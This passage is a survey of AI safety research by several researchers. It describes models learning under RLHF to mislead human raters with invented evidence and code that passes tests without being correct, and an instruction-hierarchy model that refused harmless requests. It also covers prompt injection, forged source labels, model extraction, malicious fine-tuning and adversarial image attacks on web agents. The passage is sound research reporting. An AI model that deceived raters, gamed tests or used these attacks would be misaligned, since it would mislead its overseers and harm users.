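The team then edited the paragraphs to see what would change the win rate. Adding an opening line that said the text was about the question raised it substantially. Scientific references and a confident tone made little difference or even lowered it. When the models were asked directly how convincing a paragraph was, their ratings had little to do with the win rates. The five models date from 2023, so newer ones may behave differently.

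The authors present this as a reason to filter out misinformation and perhaps to change how developers train models. It also matters for security, because a website owner could add such a line to make models side with the site more often, and the line contains no command for a filter to detect.

### Defences at OpenAI

Wallace kept working on attacks after he joined OpenAI, though his best-known work there is a defence. His homepage lists a prize-winning 2024 paper, written with Carlini and others, on recovering part of a commercial model through its public interface. With well-chosen queries, they could find the size of the model's internal layers or even the exact contents of the last one. ML Anthology also lists a 2024 paper with Steinhardt and others on covert malicious fine-tuning, in which an attacker abuses the retraining that companies offer their customers.

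A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any web pages or emails as one stream of text, which makes prompt injection possible. If a user asks an assistant to summarize her email and one message contains an order to forward her files, the assistant should summarize the order rather than obey it. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), which Wallace wrote with five co-authors, compares this lack of separation to a computer on which every program can do anything. Operating systems solved that problem by giving programs different rights.

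The paper proposes a similar ranking for models, with the developer's system message first, the user's messages second, and text from tools and websites last. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher source. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on artificial examples of such conflicts, first by showing it good answers and then with RLHF. The trained model resisted attacks better, including some kinds it had not been trained on, but it also refused some harmless requests. Such refusals are hard to avoid entirely, since a user may have good reason to ask for something that looks like an attack.

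Other AI companies now train their models to rank instructions too. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) warns that this protects users only if the surrounding software labels each piece of text correctly. Attackers have forged labels to make text from a tool appear to come from a more trusted source, and training a model to trust the labels then helps the attacker. Prompt injection remains a problem for almost every kind of product built on language models, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). Ranking instructions also does not help against a web page that persuades a model with poor arguments, as in the study with Klein.

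OpenAI's next method, deliberative alignment, uses models that reason in writing before they answer. Wallace co-wrote the December 2024 paper that introduced it with fourteen others. Earlier safety training showed a model examples of good and bad answers and left it to infer the rules. In deliberative alignment, developers teach the model the written safety rules and train it to work out how they apply to a request. They first collect examples of this reasoning from a model given the rules in its prompt, then train on those examples with the rules removed. Next they use reinforcement learning, with another model scoring the answers against the rules. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces unsafe behaviour in such models to the base model, the version before this training.

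Reasoning may help models resist attacks even without special training. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, including Wallace, let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer while under attack. In many cases the attackers' success rate fell towards zero, though some attacks kept working.

Two replies narrowed the claim. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models, but only when the reasoning was hidden. When the intermediate steps were accessible, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most in models that already resist attacks fairly well, so it seems to supplement safety training more than replace it.

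None of these defences is much use once a company publishes a model's parameters, because anyone can retrain the model to remove them. Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They trained one version on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking contests. Both did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below "High" risk in these areas. At most, gpt-oss had slightly more biological capability than other open models.

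The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The test was more demanding than asking the finished model for dangerous help and counting refusals. But all five authors worked for the company whose model they were testing, and an outsider with better methods might get more out of it. The comparison with other open models also measures only the risk that one release adds to what already exists.

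In 2026 Wallace, Song and Carlini co-wrote *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI agents can attack software. The agent receives a known flaw in a real program and must turn it into a working attack inside an isolated copy. The academic authors designed the test, while the AI companies gave feedback, access to models and some help with running it. With safeguards switched off and two hours per task, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120. The earlier GPT-5.4 solved 54. Standard software defences lowered the success rates but didn't bring them to zero. The test measures how capable a model is as an attacker and doesn't measure whether it can resist prompt injection.

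Wallace's team at OpenAI, Alignment Training, works on more than security. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Training* describes research on how models acquire lasting habits during training, such as acting honestly and expressing uncertainty. The team also has to find out whether a habit carries over to situations unlike those in the training data.

### Daniel Fried's tests of web agents

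Fried's work is further from safety. At Berkeley he, Andreas and Klein built systems that give and follow directions by considering how a listener would understand them. InCoder is a tool for programmers that fills a gap in a program by using the code on both sides. He and his coauthors didn't present it as safety research.

At Carnegie Mellon, Fried helped create WebArena, a set of working copies of websites, such as a shop and a forum, where researchers can test AI agents on everyday tasks. The first agents completed far fewer of the tasks than people did. WebArena measures ability, but the group later used a version with images to study attacks. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2025), Chen Henry Wu, Fried and others showed that barely visible changes to a single image on a web page could make an agent pursue the attacker's goal instead of the user's, even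 though the page contained no written instruction to do so. This is the only one of Fried's projects described here that he and his co-authors present as safety research.

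## Experiments with human judges and training signals: Ruiqi Zhong, Kevin Yang and Charlie Snell

Wallace can usually tell whether his attack on a model worked, but Zhong, Yang and Snell have mostly studied cases where it is harder to know whether a model has done well. There may be too much text to read, the raters may lack the skill or time to judge it, or, in one of Snell's studies, the model may not exist yet.

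In his lecture slides *Scalable Oversight for Advanced AI System*, Zhong gives the example of an AI that writes research papers and is rewarded based on reviewers' ratings. It could raise its ratings by polishing the plots, adding pointless proofs and praising the reviewers' own papers. Repeating the experiments would be a better test, but it would cost far more. Zhong proposes having a model suggest several answers, then asking people an easier question than which one is right.

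### Describing how two sets of text differ

In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022), Zhong, Snell and colleagues had one model propose descriptions of how two sets of texts differ and another model check them. A developer could use this method to look for differences between thousands of texts that a model handles well and thousands that it gets wrong.

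The first model, GPT-3, could process only about 2,000 tokens at once, so the program gave it five texts from each group and had it complete a sentence about how the second group differed. The program repeated this with other samples until it had 60 descriptions, such as "is more positive".

A description that fits ten texts may not fit the rest. The second model therefore tested each description on 400 random pairs, each with a text A from the second group and a text B from the first. It answered whether A was more positive than B, then whether B was more positive than A. The score for a pair is

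score = ½ × (V(A, B) − V(B, A) + 1)

where V is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A pair scores 1 if only A comes out as more positive, 0 if only B does, and ½ if the model gives the same answer twice. If 300 pairs score 1, 80 score ½ and 20 score 0, the description averages 0.85. The program keeps the five descriptions with the highest averages.

No training data existed for this task, so the researchers compiled 302 descriptions, had GPT-3 write texts to match, and paid crowdworkers to remove the texts that didn't. They then finetuned both models (trained them further) on the resulting data.

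They tested the system on 54 datasets that people had already split into two classes and described, and scored the best of five descriptions for each. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 matched or came close to the human description on 7% of the datasets without finetuning or checking, and on 61% with both. A 175-billion-parameter version with both reached 76%. The best system gave a description with mostly the same meaning as the human one on 31 datasets (57%).

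The researchers rated the descriptions by hand, without knowing which system had produced them. They had also tried BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are. It ranked the systems in much the same order, but it gave the best 0.930 and the worst 0.899, a small gap given that the best had 31 good matches and the worst had 4.

The system also exposed a mistake by several teams that had used a dataset called SUBJ to test whether models can recognise subjective sentences. It described the two classes as film reviews and plot summaries, which matched how the dataset had been built. A model could therefore do well on SUBJ by recognising plot summaries. But a description can separate two groups without explaining the difference. For example, "people need shelter" would pick out many earthquake reports, but it isn't what makes them earthquake reports.

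Zhong kept working on such tools. ML Anthology lists a 2024 paper with Klein and Steinhardt on explaining datasets in words, and another with Steinhardt, but not Klein, on describing differences between sets of images. A 2025 paper listed under *Ruiqi Zhong* in the index of NLP research uses language models to sort the requests a system receives by type, so developers can analyse its performance on each.

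### Labelling programs without reading them

Even experienced programmers can miss an error when they read code. Suppose someone wants the first names of students who own both a cat and a dog. A program might list the first names of cat owners and those of dog owners, then return the names that appear in both lists. It looks right, but if Alice Jones has a dog and Alice Smith has a cat, it returns "Alice" even though neither of them owns both.

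The mistake is obvious in that small example, even to people who can't read code. Zhong, Snell, Klein, Jason Eisner and colleagues (2022) used this idea to build a labelling method called APEL, described in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, generates candidate programs in SQL, the usual language for querying databases. APEL then creates a small database and runs the programs on it, and a person picks the correct output.

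A simplified example adapted from Zhong's slides shows why the choice of database matters. The question is "How old is the youngest person from department A?" Collin, 26, and Bob, 23, both work there. The table gives the output of three candidate programs, first when the database contains only these two people and then when it also includes Cathy, who is 19 and works in department B.

| What the program finds | Output without Cathy | Output with Cathy |
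|---|---|---|
| Age of the youngest person in any department | 23 | 19 |
| Age of the youngest person in department A | 23 | 23 |
| Age of the oldest person in department A | 26 | 26 |

Without Cathy in the database, the answer "23" rules out only the third program. With her, it leaves only the correct one. If the three programs start out equally likely and the person answering makes no mistakes, the expected information is −⅔ log₂ ⅔ − ⅓ log₂ ⅓ = 0.92 bits without Cathy and log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits with her. APEL searches for the most informative database with at most 30 records, because people can't work out the right output from thousands of rows.

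People make mistakes, so APEL lowers the probability of programs that disagree with an answer instead of discarding them. The researchers initially assumed that a person knows the right output 70% of the time and otherwise guesses at random. With three possible outputs, a person would then choose the right one 80% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. A single answer of "23" would raise the correct program's probability from one third to 80%. A second answer supporting it, on another database where all three programs give different outputs, would raise it to 97%.

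Eleven university students with no SQL experience and no computer science degree labelled 240 questions from SPIDER, a standard dataset. The databases they saw averaged about eight records. Codex's first choice was right 59% of the time, and the students' answers raised this to 75%, the same accuracy as the database experts who originally labelled SPIDER. The experts were more accurate than the students on the easiest questions (93% against 83%) but less accurate on the second-hardest level (63% against 73%). No choice of database could have raised accuracy above 88%, because Codex had not proposed a correct program for the remaining questions.

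The experts' 75% comes from corrections by two of the researchers, who relabelled the questions using APEL and changed 61 of the 240 original labels, with the agreement of SPIDER's corresponding author. Using APEL to set the standard may have favoured the method somewhat, although the researchers kept the original label whenever a question was ambiguous. In a simulation in which the computer always picked the right output, APEL reached 91%. The 16-point gap is only a rough measure of human error, because the simulation used a larger set of questions and treated SPIDER's uncorrected labels as true.

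The study uses a design that safety researchers call sandwiching, in which non-experts work with a model on a task that neither does well alone, and experts who know the answers score the result. APEL passed this test on short database queries. Zhong and colleagues did not train a model on the students' labels or check whether those labels would cost less than experts' labels. The method also provides no way to distinguish a fast or readable program from a slow or unreadable one that gives the same outputs.

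### Raters who accept wrong answers

APEL chooses the test cases for people. When people choose their own, a model can learn to write programs that pass those tests without being correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder to spot. Steinhardt and several Anthropic researchers were also authors, but Klein was not. Burns had argued that RLHF would fail once people could no longer judge the answers. In this experiment, people could have judged many of the answers with enough time, but they had only a few minutes.

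In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. A person with access to the story had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and a person who could run tests had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The researchers hired 35 freelancers for the stories and 10 students with Python experience for the programs, and paid them more for correct judgements.

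They compared 7-billion-parameter models before and after RLHF. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on general chat preferences. For the programs, they rewarded passing each problem's two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Passing these two tests correlated with the raters' judgements at 0.59, almost as closely as the raters agreed with each other (0.63), while actual correctness correlated at only 0.49.

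After RLHF, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the share that were correct barely rose. The table gives the error rates as percentages.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | All judgements that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0 → 65.1 | 42.9 → 58.5 |
| Stories, general chat preferences | 46.7 → 70.2 | 40.8 → 48.2 |
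| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6 → 47.9 | 31.3 → 45.7 |

In the first row, people did worse than chance. Reduced effort doesn't explain this, since they took the full three minutes on the stories both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it. Before RLHF, a wrong program typically failed the first test a person wrote. Afterwards, some wrong programs passed all of a person's tests, and the code was harder to read. On the stories, the model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people much less often.

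A probe that reads the model's activations scored 99.3%, on a scale where 50% is chance, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the model trained with RLHF. The usual version of this probe learns from just two examples, a "yes" and a "no" to the question of whether the AI is helpful, so its failure is weak evidence against better probes. But it suggests that a detector that works on deception that researchers trained in deliberately may miss the kind that ordinary training produces.

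In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute that the training was ordinary. They went through the study's code and found that the reward models weren't given the stories, so they couldn't check answers against the text. The model being trained was given only the beginning of each story. GPT-4o, which the critics used as a judge, rated about 87% of these excerpts as too incomplete to settle the question. A model can't learn to answer correctly under these conditions, though it can still learn to sound convincing. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

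The critics repeated the training with the general reward model. The original code reproduced the original result. They then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model that could process them, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though it didn't repeat the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy. So the missing text was probably not the only cause of that pattern.

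The original authors replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real raters don't have time to check long documents either. That is reasonable to study, but their paper didn't mention it and described the training as standard. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat any of the human judgements, and they agree that training on human approval can reward misleading people. The human results still show that people accept more wrong answers when training rewards plausibility and the model lacks the means to answer correctly. They don't show how often this happens in normal RLHF, and the increases in the table probably overstate it.

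Snell, Wallace and others had found in 2023 that raters can be too generous even without RLHF. They trained smaller models on ChatGPT's answers, and crowdworkers rated these models as competitive with ChatGPT. Automatic tests of knowledge and reasoning showed that the models had learned ChatGPT's style but little of its ability. In the work on describing text, by contrast, human ratings had been more informative than the automatic score.

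### Kevin Yang: training without human labels

Yang's route to alignment was controlled generation, which means making a model's text have a chosen property. FUDGE, a method he and Klein published in 2021, leaves the language model unchanged and adds a small classifier. At each step the classifier estimates whether the finished text will have the property if a given word comes next:

P(next word | text so far, property) ∝ P(next word | text so far) × P(property | text so far + next word)

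Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and the classifier estimates the chance of a polite text at 0.2 after the first word and 0.9 after the second. Multiplying each pair gives 0.12 and 0.36, and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the second word a probability of 0.75. The classifier has to run every time the model writes. Training the model with RLHF avoids that but requires many human comparisons.

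In *RLCD* (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation), Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) replaced those comparisons with pairs of answers generated from opposite prompts. The method sends the same request to a model twice, with one prompt encouraging, for example, a harmless answer and the other a harmful one. The program labels the answer from the first prompt as better without anyone reading either. The rest of the training works as in RLHF.

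The main alternative was reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model writes two answers to the same prompt and a model judges which is better. The two answers are often about equally good, which makes the judgement unreliable. RLCD uses opposite prompts, which produce answers that differ more. It outperformed RLAIF on harmlessness, helpfulness and story outlines, whether the model that produced the training pairs had 7 or 30 billion parameters. It also beat context distillation, which trains a model to answer without a prompt as it would with one.

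The labels can still be wrong. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) notes that the "good" prompt can produce the worse answer, either by chance or because the model misunderstands the instructions. Its proposed method has the model score both answers afterwards, so that the training doesn't rely on the prompts alone. Both methods depend on how the model interprets "harmless". They avoid the cost of human raters and some of their errors, but no human is there to catch the mistake if the model judges a harmful answer to be harmless.

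### Charlie Snell: forecasting new abilities

Language models' average error at predicting text falls smoothly as developers train them with more compute, or processing power, but their scores on a particular task can be much less predictable. Several generations of models may do no better than chance on a test before one suddenly does well, which researchers call emergence. This is a problem for safety because developers may want to prepare for a dangerous ability before a model has it.

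In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace, Klein and Levine (2024) looked for an earlier signal of emergent capabilities. They found that finetuning on a task makes the jump in performance appear in smaller models. They finetuned with different amounts of data, measured how far each amount moved the jump, and fitted a curve to the results. They used the curve to estimate when a model given only a few examples in its prompt would begin to succeed.

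They tried this on four tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, where larger open models had already made the jump, so they could check the forecasts. In some cases they used the small models to predict correctly whether a model trained with up to four times as much compute would succeed. GPT-3 took far more than four times the compute of GPT-2, so a forecast with that range could have missed a jump between them. The method also needs training examples for the ability, so it can't be used to predict an ability that nobody has thought to test.

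### More computing at the time of use

Snell's best-known paper is about test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. The simplest way to use more of it is to generate N answers and have a second model, the verifier, choose the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.1 and N = 16, that is about 81%. With p = 0.001 it is under 2%, so extra attempts help little on problems the model almost never solves. The verifier can also fail to choose a right answer when there is one.

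*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared more elaborate approaches on mathematics problems, including using a verifier to score partial solutions and guide the search for a full one, and having the model revise its own answers. The best approach depended heavily on how hard the problem was, and choosing it to suit each problem was more than four times as efficient as picking the best of N answers. With the same total compute, a small model given extra test-time compute could beat one 14 times its size, but only on problems where it already had some success.

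*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) went much further, reporting that with a well-chosen strategy, a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500, a selection from the mathematics problems Burns had helped to collect. It also reported that a 7-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's o1. The best strategy depended on the model and the verifier, so Snell's method doesn't carry over unchanged. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (2025), Wang, Zhang and colleagues showed that using the least computation doesn't always give the fastest answer. One long chain of reasoning used fewer tokens than a vote among several shorter ones, but the vote could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster because the attempts ran at the same time.

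The larger change came from training. A month after Snell's paper, OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Leading companies then adopted this approach, and a model no longer needs a separate verifier to benefit from more time to reason.

Snell and colleagues presented the study as capability research, a step towards "generally self-improving agents". The study matters for safety because a model's abilities are not fixed when training ends. A company that tests a model with little computing power may underestimate what a user with more can do, and a rule that covers only models above a certain amount of training compute may miss a smaller model that uses more compute to answer. Wallace and his colleagues at OpenAI found that more computing can also help a model resist attacks. But a program that searches thousands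 of answers for the one its verifier scores highest has more chances to find a wrong answer that the verifier accepts.
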